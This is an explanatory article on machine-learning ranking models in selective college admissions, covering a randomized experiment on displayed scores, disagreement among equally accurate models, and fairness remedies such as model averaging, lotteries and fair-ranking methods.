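No applicant can go through admissions twice, once with each score, so the researchers relied on the random draw that decided which score reviewers saw. For example, among applicants who got a 7 from Model 1 and a 4 from Model 2, reviewers saw the 7 for about half and the 4 for the rest. Because the split was random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, and a consistent difference in their admission rates would come from the displayed score.

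The researchers made this comparison separately for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher and those whom Model 2 scored higher, then averaged the two results, weighted by group size.

| | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.3 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.6 |
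| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.4 |

The overall estimate is 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.21. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five. As a check, the researchers compared the 5,240 applicants who received the same decile from both models. The draw could not change these applicants' scores, and their admission rates did not differ detectably.

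The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. That rules out a large effect in absolute terms, but the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, so a gain of 1.1 points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The estimated effect is a relative increase of about a tenth, or roughly 30 extra admissions among the 7,150 or so applicants for whom reviewers saw the higher score. An effect of that size could be real, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

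Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile, which Lee, Alvero and colleagues take as a sign that the scores affected decisions. This is weak evidence, because the models had learned to predict this office's decisions from the same applications its reviewers read. Applicants with high scores would have been admitted at higher rates even if nobody had looked at the scores.

### Larger gaps and the edge of the top pool

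If reviewers were following the score, a gap of five deciles should affect admission more than a gap of one. The next table combines both directions of disagreement, using the admission rates in the paper. (In the paper's own breakdown by gap, the differences for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher have the wrong sign.)

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in points | Standard error |
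|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

The effect grows up to a gap of three deciles, then disappears and reverses. Reviewers had no obvious reason to reward a score that was three deciles higher but punish one that was five higher. The reversal also depends on very few people. With a gap of five deciles, the university admitted one applicant whose higher score was shown and 11 whose lower score was shown. Chance probably contributed to both results, although the one at three deciles is harder to dismiss.

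The main concern in the ranking studies is applicants whom one model places in the top pool and another does not. At least 1,880 people in the experiment were in that position, because one model gave them a 9 or 10 and the other gave them a score at least two deciles lower. The paper gives admission rates for all but about 40 of them. Based on those rates, the university admitted about 8.5 percent when reviewers saw the top-pool score and 5.8 percent when they saw the lower one, a difference of 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2.

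That is what one would expect if a place in the top pool helped. But the researchers did not single out this group, and subgroups chosen after the results are known often show differences that later studies fail to find. Among everyone with at least one score of 9 or 10, including those whose scores were only one decile apart, the researchers found no consistent effect. An admissions office could test this by repeating the experiment with applicants near the edge of the top pool.

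The researchers also found no significant effect in any of the eight demographic groups they examined. The largest estimate was 1.6 points, for under-represented minority (URM) applicants, but the comparison included only 1,740 of them. The interval for that estimate runs from about −0.9 to 4.0 points, which is too wide to rule out an effect of the displayed score on these applicants.

### Why reviewers may not have followed the score

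Reviewers may have paid the score little attention, or they may have generally relied on it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. If reviewers ignored the score, the result is weak evidence about a college where staff depend on one. If they discounted small differences, a model that was wrong by many deciles might still mislead them.

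The result counts against strong anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, which researchers have observed in laboratory studies of people working under time pressure. The office had experienced staff, presented the score to them as a rough guide to where to focus, and never used it as a cutoff. Any of these could explain the weak response, but the experiment did not vary them.

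The score may also have given reviewers little information that wasn't already in the file. The models used grades, courses, essays and activities, while reviewers also had recommendation letters. New information can change a reader's opinion. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (Rothstein, 2022), a later paper on the Berkeley letters, found that including them modestly improved results for the average underrepresented applicant, even though these applicants tended to receive weaker letters.

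The experiment does not settle whether reading order matters. Reviewers could use the score to decide which files to read first, so the measured effect should include any benefit of being read early. But the paper does not report when they read each file. If reviewers seldom followed the scores, or finished every file before the class was full, the experiment could show no effect even though order would matter at a college that worked differently.

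### Removing race is a different kind of change

Both models in the experiment used race, and switching between them raised some applicants' scores and lowered others' without changing the average. Removing race from a model lowers the scores of many URM applicants together. In the ranking study, this cut their share of the top pool from 53 to 20 percent. Reviewers who can disregard scattered differences between individuals might still respond to a drop that affects a whole group.

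Model 2 gave URM applicants a slightly higher average decile than Model 1 did (7.9 versus 7.4), and the gap was about the same size for first-generation applicants. Lee, Alvero and colleagues attribute these gaps to changes in admission patterns between the training years. The shift did not lead to a detectable difference in admissions, but half a decile is too small to represent the effect of removing race.

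Admissions records from after June 2023 cannot easily show whether changes in a model's scores affect who is admitted. The ruling that month changed both what a model may use and what reviewers may consider, so a fall in URM admissions could be due to either change. A college could test the effect of scores by randomising between two race-blind models, or by showing reviewers the scores for some applications and hiding them for others.

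### Scores with consequences attached

Judges in Virginia have responded to scores more clearly. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that the state's courts began using in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, even though the two groups posed almost the same risk.

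A separate score for sex offenders instead raised the top of the recommended range for people above a cutoff. People just above the cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. For people near either cutoff, a point or two on the score could change the sentence substantially.

Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative sentence on the basis of their nonviolent score received one. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose scores tended to be high. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to that of older defendants, while full compliance would have raised it by 15. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges probably had aims other than preventing reoffending, and that the score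 did not detectably improve public safety.

The Virginia score came with a recommendation at a fixed cutoff, while reviewers could interpret the admissions score as they liked. A top pool falls somewhere between the two. It is closer to the admissions experiment if an office uses it only as a rough order for reading files. But if staff come to see it as the list of serious candidates, applicants near its edge could be in much the same position as defendants near a Virginia cutoff.

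Some admissions offices already act on a computer's score. At the University of California, Davis, a senior reader steps in when the first reader's score differs from the score a computer predicts from the applicant's quantitative data. Readers must also match the predicted score at least 75 percent of the time or get more practice before they may continue. These rules appear in the University of California's *Annual Report on Undergraduate Admissions Requirements and Comprehensive Review* (2026).

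Unlike reviewers in the experiment, readers under the Davis rules have a reason to agree with the computer. The rules also make the details of the model important. In the fall 2024 cycle, 38 percent of applications needed the extra reading. The office then adjusted the predicted scores, and a year later only 15 percent needed it. Senior readers changed about half of the scores they checked, so at the 38 percent rate they changed scores for about one applicant in five.

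A new model can unintentionally change how a university treats an applicant, as Berkeley's handling of recommendation letters shows. In 2015 and 2016, Berkeley used a computer model to help choose which applicants to invite to send letters. The first version predicted the score a reader would give and selected applicants with predicted scores in the middle of the range. The second predicted the chance of a "Possible" rating and selected everyone above 50 percent.

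Both models were meant to find borderline cases, but they chose different applicants. The 2015 model was less likely to choose applicants from four groups that Berkeley considers underrepresented, defined by income, parents' education, high school and race or ethnicity. In 2016 these groups made up 97 percent of the applicants chosen by the model. Rothstein believes the staff did not intend such a large change and had built the second model in a hurry. He compared applicants just above and just below the 50 percent line to see whether an invitation affected admission, but too few applicants were near the line to give a clear answer.

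### How often human readers agree

A college that abandons its model must still rely on human readers, who do not always agree either. After Berkeley made its 2016 decisions, Rothstein had experienced readers rescore 9,993 of the applications. Like the original second readers, they could see the first reader's score, but they did not see the recommendation letters. The only ratings were Yes, Possible and No.

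The two readings produced different ratings for about 41 percent of applicants. The rating was higher with letters for 26 percent and lower for 15 percent. If readers had assigned ratings at random, in the proportions the office used for this group, the two ratings would have differed for about 63 percent of applicants.

The letters caused some of that disagreement. Berkeley had told readers that letters could help an applicant but not harm one. If readers followed that instruction, the letters cannot explain why 15 percent of applicants did worse when readers had them. Ordinary differences between readers should raise ratings about as often as they lower them, so they would account for roughly 30 of the 41 points. But Rothstein could not confirm that readers followed the instruction, and the readers in the second exercise may have been slightly stricter. The sample also contained many borderline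 applicants, and readers are most likely to disagree about those.

Large disagreements are much rarer. In the fall 2025 cycle, Berkeley sent 3.3 percent of its first-year applications to a third review, for reasons such as a gap of more than one point between two readers' recommendations. *Rubric-based holistic review* (2021) cites an earlier study of undergraduate admissions in which reviewers' overall scores varied substantially in only 3 percent of cases. These figures are compatible with Rothstein's, because most of the differences he counted could have been a single step on the scale.

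This evidence doesn't show whether people or models are more consistent. The two models placed 73 percent of applicants in different deciles, but ten deciles leave much more room for disagreement than three ratings. A fair comparison would have several independent readers and several retrained models score the same applications on the same scale.

How much a disagreement between readers affects an applicant also depends on how the college combines their ratings. In Berkeley's College of Letters and Science, almost everyone with a Yes from at least one reader got in, so one sceptical reader seldom did much harm. Mechanical engineering usually admitted only applicants with a Yes from both readers, so a single "Possible" was usually enough to keep someone out.

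## Is an inconsistent ranking unfair, and what can be done about it?

An inconsistent ranking is not necessarily unfair to the applicants it leaves out, because a college with more good candidates than places must reject some of them for slight reasons. It is harder to defend if the college treats the order of nearly tied applicants as a judgement of merit, or if many colleges use the same model and all pass over the same person. A college can make its ranking steadier or settle close cases by an open lottery, but neither step by itself makes the top pool more representative.

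### The missing reason

Suppose 400 of 1,000 retrained models place an applicant, Nadia, in the top pool, but the model the college happens to use does not. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why anyone should have to accept a bad result when an equally accurate model would have given a better one. They call this a "crisis in justifiability". Cooper and colleagues argue that when models split almost evenly, the training process gives too little confidence in either result to justify it.

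The objection shows that the college cannot honestly claim to have found Nadia weaker than the applicants just above her. But it applies equally to the person who got the last place, whom perhaps 420 of the models selected. Somebody has to miss out, and the models' disagreement does not show that it should be somebody other than Nadia. Black and colleagues cite a similar point by the legal scholar Kim, that nobody is entitled to have an organisation choose one model over another that is equally accurate.

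The objection is stronger when applied to how the college chose. Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which was deliberately left to chance. A college that never retrains its model has made an arbitrary choice about Nadia. If it had known about the disagreement and drawn lots, she might have had the same chance of a place, but the college could have explained why it used chance.

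Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, are more concerned about lost predictability. A job applicant whose result varies from model to model cannot tell which openings to pursue, or whether another year of experience would help. In their experiment with 2,779 records of applications to Canadian companies, predictions varied more for women than for men. They argue that Canadian courts should treat greater unpredictability for a protected group as discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

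This argument is weaker for college admissions, even apart from the difference in law. Most people apply to a particular college once and never learn why it rejected them, so they have little chance to adjust. Comparing arbitrariness between groups can also mislead, because arbitrariness depends on each group's selection rate. At the rates the race-aware model produced, two retrained models could disagree about as many as 46 percent of under-represented minority (URM) applicants, but at most 20 percent of other applicants. A court that looked only at arbitrariness might decide that the policy burdened URM applicants, the group it helped most.

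### The same model everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman do not think a single arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. In their view, an employer has no general duty to applicants to make the choice that best serves its own aims. As Black and colleagues summarise their argument, arbitrariness becomes a problem when one algorithm shuts a person out of opportunities everywhere, for example because every lender uses it.

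If Nadia applies to five similar colleges, she might have a 40 percent chance of reaching the top pool at each. If the colleges use separate models whose errors are unrelated, the chance that she misses every top pool is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If they share one model, it is 60 percent, even though her chance at each college is the same.

The university in the admissions studies trained its model on its own decisions, so the model's errors should differ from those of other colleges. But about a thousand colleges receive the same Common App form, and a vendor could sell one model to many of them. Creel and Hellman's argument would then give Nadia a strong complaint, if being in the top pool affects admission. At the one university where researchers tested this, changing the displayed score made little difference.

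They may be too lenient towards a college that acts alone. If Nadia can afford only her state's leading public university, one arbitrary result there could harm her more than several rejections elsewhere. The number of colleges that share a model is therefore an imperfect measure of the harm.

### Fair chances

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) adopt the philosopher John Broome's reason for preferring a lottery. For Broome, a person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason to give it to that person, for example because of need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that a person with a slightly weaker claim should get a slightly smaller chance rather than no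 chance.

Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair if someone with a weak claim beats someone with a far stronger one. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of survival are 99 and 1 percent. They therefore also propose partial lotteries, in which the strongest candidates receive places outright and only those near the cutoff enter a draw. Nadia would enter the draw, while an applicant whom all 1,000 models select would receive a place outright.

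They also argue that, because predictions may be wrong, a college that always follows the same ranking repeats the same mistakes about the same people, while a lottery spreads the mistakes around. They limit this argument to scarce goods. A criminal court should not draw lots, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how they compare with other defendants.

For Nadia, this is the most convincing of the positions, because it accepts that someone must lose and still gives her a chance of a place. Its weak point is how it measures applicants' claims. The fact that 400 models selected her reflects how the training process behaves, not how much she deserves a place. An applicant whose talents past reviewers undervalued might get no votes, and so would never enter a draw based on votes.

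### Rejecting prediction altogether

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) object to systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They argue that recurring flaws, which are hard to fix with better technology, cancel the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws. A model that ranked applicants more consistently would not meet this objection, because Nadia's rank would still depend on a prediction.

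The objection only partly applies to a ranking model. The model estimates what the college would have decided about Nadia, not how she will do in her studies, and staff make the final decision. Without the model, her result would still depend partly on chance, since Berkeley's human readers gave different ratings to about 41 percent of the applicants they rescored. But it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the college, which should at least show that its model works better than a simpler reading order.

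Members of the public seem less troubled than many scholars are when equally good models give different results. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed online workers about eight tasks, such as deciding whom to treat or hire, before and after explaining that this can happen. The explanation made participants more doubtful that the results were fair, but no more doubtful that using a model was appropriate. They preferred to let a human expert decide the cases where models differed, strongly opposed ignoring the differences, and liked a random choice least.

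### Averaging many models

A college can reduce retraining noise by training many models and combining their results. It could, for example, retrain its model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and rank new applicants by their average predicted probability or by how many models select them. The highest-ranked 20 percent would still form the top pool. If the college repeated the procedure on the same records, it would get nearly the same list, because the random differences between the samples mostly average out.

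Averaging also tends to improve accuracy, and it is practical for small models. Cooper and colleagues needed about ten hours of computing for their several million models. Ganesh and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for much larger systems, such as those that assess video interviews.

A majority vote still leaves some arbitrariness. It cannot settle an even split, and *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* explains why stable scores can still produce an unstable ranking. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their order. If the last place goes to someone with 401 votes and Nadia has 400, a slightly different set of past applications could have put her ahead.

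Averaging can also change group shares, sometimes for the worse. Suppose 20 uncertain applicants compete for ten places, and each model selects an applicant from group A with a probability of 60 percent and one from group B with a probability of 40 percent.

| | Applicants | Average places under a single model | Places after ranking by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Group B | 10 | 4 | 0 |

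Everyone in group A has more votes than anyone in group B, so the combined ranking turns group B's modest disadvantage into complete exclusion. The ranking is also perfectly consistent. Real groups overlap much more than these, and averaging could also raise a group's share if its members were slightly ahead near the cutoff. Lee, Harvey and colleagues did not report the racial make-up of a top pool chosen by averaging.

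Cooper and colleagues measured error rates by group, using New York mortgage data. Individual models missed 10.1 percent of Hispanic or Latino people with a positive outcome and 9.4 percent of everyone else. After the researchers averaged the models and withheld the least consistent predictions, the rates were 8.0 and 5.8 percent. Both rates fell, but the gap between them grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. In the experiment with Brazilian exam data, averaging kept the gap between groups low, but the researchers had already corrected those models for group fairness.

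### Withholding a verdict

A college can instead use the model's result only where retrained models agree. It sets a minimum self-consistency, ranks the applicants who meet it, and passes the rest to staff without a score. Nadia's self-consistency of 0.52 would fall below any reasonable minimum.

The main drawback is that many applicants would get no result. With a minimum of 0.95, this would happen to all the uncertain applicants, about 4,800 under the race-aware model and 6,500 under the race-blind one. A lower minimum would leave fewer applicants without a result but allow more disagreement.

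Cooper and colleagues also withheld fewer predictions by averaging models in batches and then checking whether the batches agreed, but the remaining predictions were less accurate than under the simpler method. On the Old Adult income data, individual models misclassified 17 percent of people. Averaging first reduced the error rate among the remaining predictions to 14 percent, while the simpler method reduced it to 8 percent. The simpler method withheld predictions for men more often than for women, and averaging first made those rates more equal.

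The effect on group shares depends on how staff handle the uncertain applicants. Meyer and colleagues note that withholding a decision often amounts to a refusal, as when a lender takes no action on a loan application. If an office read the reliably top applicants first and the uncertain ones last, Nadia would lose even her 40 percent chance of an early reading. If staff chose among the uncertain applicants, their judgement would determine each group's share. Jain and colleagues warn that human inconsistency is no substitute for a fair lottery, because social biases can concentrate the bad results on marginalised groups.

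### Letting the top pool grow

When scores near the cutoff are too close to separate candidates reliably, a college can admit more people to the top pool than it planned. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* proposes keeping the k highest-scoring candidates, where k is the planned size, and adding anyone whom a small change in the scores would clearly place among them. Specifically, a candidate is added if a change of total size less than ε could lift that candidate above the score in position k + 1 by a margin of ε/√2. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to everyone's scores. The college sets ε according to how much its scores usually change when it removes one past record.

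Under this definition, a candidate who scores less than about 0.29ε below the last planned place always joins, and one who scores more than 0.71ε below it never does. Between those limits, the result depends on how many other candidates are close. For example, with four places, an ε of 0.05, and scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.74, the fifth candidate joins and the sixth does not.

The rule guarantees that when a past record is removed, the old and new lists share at least k names, for all but a chosen small fraction of records. The paper also proves that no comparable rule can give this guarantee while listing exactly k names more often.

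But removing one record is a much smaller change than drawing a new bootstrap sample. To protect every applicant whose result varied between bootstrap samples, the office would have to add them all to the top pool, alongside the applicants who reliably placed there. The pool would grow from 3,100 people to about 6,200 under the race-aware model and 7,300 under the race-blind one. Nadia would be guaranteed an early reading, but so would nearly half of all applicants under the race-blind model, and the pool would do little to help staff set priorities.

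Enlarging the pool doesn't remove anyone, so the number of URM applicants in it cannot fall, although their share can. They made up 20 percent of the race-blind top pool and 16 percent of all applicants, so their share must eventually fall as the pool grows toward including every applicant.

### Reconciling models that disagree

An algorithm called Reconcile, by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, uses past outcomes to correct two models that disagree. It finds a group of people to whom one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It compares each model's average prediction for that group with what happened, and shifts the predictions of a model that was wrong. It repeats this until few disagreements remain.

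For example, suppose one model predicts a 60 percent chance of admission, on average, for a tenth of past applicants, and another predicts 30 percent. The college actually admitted 35 percent of them. The first model was too high by 25 points, so the algorithm lowers its predictions for the whole group by that amount. The model's average squared error falls by the group's share of the data times the square of the correction:

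0.1 × 0.25² ≈ 0.006

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the algorithm 4,517 times on five datasets covering subjects such as crime, credit and income. It finished within seven rounds every time and almost always removed all disagreement, as they defined it.

That definition is too loose for selective admissions. Behzad and colleagues counted two predictions as different only if they were more than 20 percentage points apart. The university in the ranking study admitted about 5 percent of applicants, so two models might give Nadia 4 and 7 percent, on opposite sides of the cutoff, and the algorithm would not count them as different. A college could set a stricter limit, but it would need more past records to tell which of two similar predictions was closer to the truth.

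Reconciling more than two models brings back some arbitrariness, because the result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes them. On the COMPAS data, reordering the models changed measures of the remaining disagreement by more than 0.1 in some cases.

Behzad and colleagues also proved that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a less accurate model limits the second model's error for that group. The guarantee covers only groups whose share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α), where ε is the difference between predictions that counts as disagreement and α is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree. With the values in their experiments, 0.2 and 0.05, the minimum is about 97 percent, so the guarantee covers no minority. The algorithm may perform better than the proof guarantees, but the result concerns accuracy, not any group's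 share of places.

### A lottery among uncertain applicants

Jain and colleagues describe a lottery that uses retrained models directly. Candidates whom every model selects receive a place. The remaining places go one by one to other candidates in a weighted draw, where each person's weight is the share of models that selected them.

They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, with enough places in a support programme for a quarter of them. The aim was to choose people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, which was true of 44 percent overall. They trained 11 models of each type on random halves of the training data.

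| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | People in the lottery | Correct choices without a lottery | Correct choices with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The lottery reduced accuracy only slightly, even when it decided almost a third of the places. Accuracy fell more when the same number of places were drawn among people near the cutoff without using the models' votes, especially with decision trees, where correct choices fell to 58.9 percent.

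Jain and colleagues also tried a lottery for people unlike most others in the data, whom the models might all misjudge. It redistributed only 1 to 3 percent of the places but reduced the share of correct choices by 0.4 to 0.7 points, so it lost more correct choices for each place redistributed.

When several simulated decision-makers used a partial lottery, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20 percent, while the share of correct choices fell by 2 percentage points. Having fewer people rejected everywhere is the benefit that matters most to Creel and Hellman. This benefit would be smaller where colleges already use different models.

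Under the race-blind admissions model, the college could use a similar lottery, giving places to the roughly 780 applicants who reliably rank at the top and drawing the other 2,300 from about 6,500 uncertain ones. With 400 votes, Nadia would have a chance of around 40 percent, about the same as before the college chose its model, but the college would no longer have to present a near-tie as a judgement about her. It would have to persuade applicants to accept the lottery, since a random choice was the least popular option in the survey by Meyer and colleagues.

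Each group's share of places in a lottery would depend on who entered and how the college weighted their chances. If each applicant's chance equalled the share of race-blind models that selected them, the URM share of the top pool would average about 20 percent, as it does across those models. If all entrants had the same chance and 18 percent were URM applicants, about 18 percent of the winners would be too. With 2,300 places, the share would rarely differ from that by much more than a percentage point, so the result for each group would be quite predictable even though each individual's result was left to chance.

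### Choosing among equally accurate models

Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that organisations in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for equally accurate models that do less harm to disadvantaged groups. A college could do a similar search by retraining its race-blind model 1,000 times and choosing the version with the highest URM share in its top pool. The gain would probably be small, because random changes in who makes the pool tend to cancel out across thousands of applicants. Changing the features or the training target would give the college a wider choice.

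According to Black and colleagues, Kim has argued that some efforts to reduce unequal effects need no special legal justification, because no single model is the correct baseline. But Kim made that argument before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, and a college that chose a model because of the racial make-up of the top pool it produced could not count on a court to agree. The choice would also not make individual results more consistent. Nadia's place would still depend on one model among many, although the college would now have a reason for choosing it.

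## How can a policy change be judged on both levels at once?

A college can retrain its ranking model many times under the old policy and again under the new one, estimate each applicant's chance of reaching the top pool under both, and report the results by group and by individual. Researchers have developed most of the methods this requires, including measures of merit, diversity and individual treatment. The college still has to decide what counts as merit and how much consistency it would give up for representation.

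### What the admissions study measured

Lee, Harvey and colleagues offer their study as a template for looking beyond group fairness. It reports group shares and merit proxies alongside self-consistency, but it does not compare the same applicant's results under the old and new policies, so it cannot show who gained or lost a reliable place.

The researchers also did not test any published methods for making rankings fair. They expected that colleges could no longer use methods that need demographic data, and left it to others to develop lawful ones. But a college can still judge a policy using the measures these methods are based on, even if it never uses the methods to rank applicants.

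### Equal chances for equal skill

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, model a selective college whose applicants belong to a privileged group A or a disadvantaged group B. Skill follows the same bell curve in both groups, but the college cannot see it. It sees features such as grades, letters and test scores, each of which equals the applicant's skill plus some noise. If skill has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the college's best estimate of it is:

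estimate = Σ wₖ × (featureₖ − biasₖ) / (1 + Σ wₖ)

The bias is the average noise in a feature for the applicant's group, and w is the feature's precision (1 divided by the variance of the noise). The college can correct for bias, for example by comparing an applicant's advanced courses with what the school offered, but it cannot correct for imprecision. When the features are less precise for group B, the formula pulls that group's estimates closer to the average, and fewer of its members clear a high cutoff.

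Garg and colleagues judge a policy by three measures. Academic merit is the average skill of the admitted students, and diversity is group B's share of them. The individual fairness gap compares two applicants of equal skill q:

gap(q) = P(admitted, given skill q and group A) − P(admitted, given skill q and group B)

The next table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The groups are the same size, the college admits 10 percent of applicants, and the features have a total precision of 4 for group A and 1 for group B. The test contributes 0.75 to each total, so it provides most of the college's information about group B. An applicant with a skill of 2 is more skilled than about 98 percent of the others.

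| | One cutoff, with test | Equal shares, with test | One cutoff, no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of the class | 37% | 50% | 15% |
| Average skill of the class | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| Chance for a group A applicant with skill 2 | 93% | 87% | 95% |
| Chance for a group B applicant with skill 2 | 48% | 57% | 14% |

Affirmative action that uses separate cutoffs to give each group half the places narrows the gap between the two strong applicants' chances of admission from about 45 percentage points to 30. Garg and colleagues proved that it always reduces group A's advantage but never removes it for the most skilled applicants. The advantage remains because separate cutoffs don't make the college's estimates for group B any more precise. Among weaker applicants, the advantage can reverse. In this example, group B applicants with a skill below about 1.05 have a better chance than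 equally skilled applicants in group A.

If everyone can take the test, dropping it lowers the average skill of the students admitted from both groups. It also reduces diversity if the remaining features are much less informative about group B, as they are here. The result can change if a test requirement keeps people from applying. In the example, dropping the test raises group B's share only if fewer than about 27 percent of the group have access to it. Using data from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues simulated some realistic settings in which dropping the test improved all the measures and others in which it worsened them all.

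They also simulated a college that ignores group membership when it estimates skill. In the setting they chose, this college had a larger gap at every skill level than one that considered group membership, and its class was weaker and less diverse.

Retraining a model would not reveal this gap, since a ranking can be wrong in the same way each time. A college also can't calculate the gap directly, because it does not know anyone's true skill. The closest substitute is to compare applicants from different groups who have the same value on a proxy for merit.

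### Sharing the cost of a group target

Separate cutoffs keep applicants in order within each group, but this can be impossible when each applicant belongs to several groups. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, give the example of choosing a committee of four from 12 candidates, which must include two men, two women and at least one member of each race.

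| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The two best men and two best women are all white, so any committee that meets the targets must pass over a stronger candidate in some group. The highest-scoring committee that meets them is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the best men and the best white candidates, but leaves out the two best women, the two best Black candidates and the two best Asian candidates. Choosing A, C, E and K instead lowers the total by one point and includes a top scorer from every group except Asian candidates.

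Yang and colleagues measure this loss in two ways. The simpler measure divides a group's lowest accepted score by its highest rejected score. For women on the first committee, that is 86/96, or about 0.90. The other measure is calculated for each accepted member of a group. Among everyone in the group who scored at least as high as that member, it divides the total score of those accepted by the total score of all of them. The lowest result is the group's value. For women, this is 90/(96 + 95 + 90), or 0.32, on the first committee and 0.40 on the second. The researchers then look for the selection that is best for the worst-treated group, then for the next worst, and so on.

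*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) applies the same idea to individuals. It ranks four men and four women under a rule that guarantees each sex about half of the top positions. In the best single ranking, one man drops one place, another drops two, and the other two don't drop. A lottery over four rankings that all obey the rule can instead lower each man by 0.75 places on average. (One of the rankings printed in the paper has two people in the wrong order, and these figures are correct once those two are swapped.) A college could publish the rankings and their odds, then hold the draw in public.

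The method can also spread losses too evenly. In the earlier example with ten applicants and four places, reserving two places for group B means that one of A1, A2 and A3 must lose a place. If only gaining or losing a place counts, the fairest lottery by this standard gives each of them a two-in-three chance of a place, although A1 scored 97 and A3 scored 90.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) makes the chances depend on how sure the college is about such differences. It describes each applicant's merit as a range of possible values with probabilities attached. For every applicant and every list length k, a fair ranking method must satisfy:

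chance of a place in the top k ≥ φ × probability of being among the k best by merit

The college sets φ between 0 and 1. When φ is 1, an applicant with a 40 percent probability of being among the best fifth must have at least a 40 percent chance of reaching the top pool. A fixed ranking by expected merit can fail this test badly, because the applicant just below the cutoff has no chance of reaching the pool. A college can pass the test by drawing one set of merits at random from the probabilities and ranking all applicants by those merits.

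This approach does not use group membership, so an American college could adopt it, but it does not aim for any particular group share. It also needs credible probabilities of merit, which the votes of retrained models do not provide.

A college can also look for a single formula that meets its group targets. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, describes an admissions officer who weights grades and SAT scores equally and finds only 150 women and 30 Black applicants among the top 500, when the targets are 200 and 50. The method searches for the smallest change in the weights that meets both targets, perhaps 54 percent for grades and 46 percent for the SAT. The same formula applies to everyone, which avoids the legal risk of judging groups by different criteria. But a college that chose its weights to reach a racial target would still have to defend that choice. New weights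 can also change the order of applicants within a group.

### A proposal for the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that good average accuracy is not enough, because European law already requires attention to individuals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to cover accuracy for "specific persons" in their documentation. Where appropriate, their instructions to users must also include this information.

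Their reading is open to dispute. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", which could mean kinds of people rather than each individual. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose the persons, and they propose measuring everyone. Their measure is the conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / number of models

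An applicant's conflict ratio is the share of models that disagree with the majority decision, so it can't exceed 0.5. If 400 of 1,000 models select an applicant, the ratio is 0.4. For a whole pool, the reported figure is the share of applicants whose ratio is above a chosen level. Among 1,000 models, a self-consistency of 0.95 corresponds to a conflict ratio of 0.025, so a cutoff at either value identifies the same uncertain applicants.

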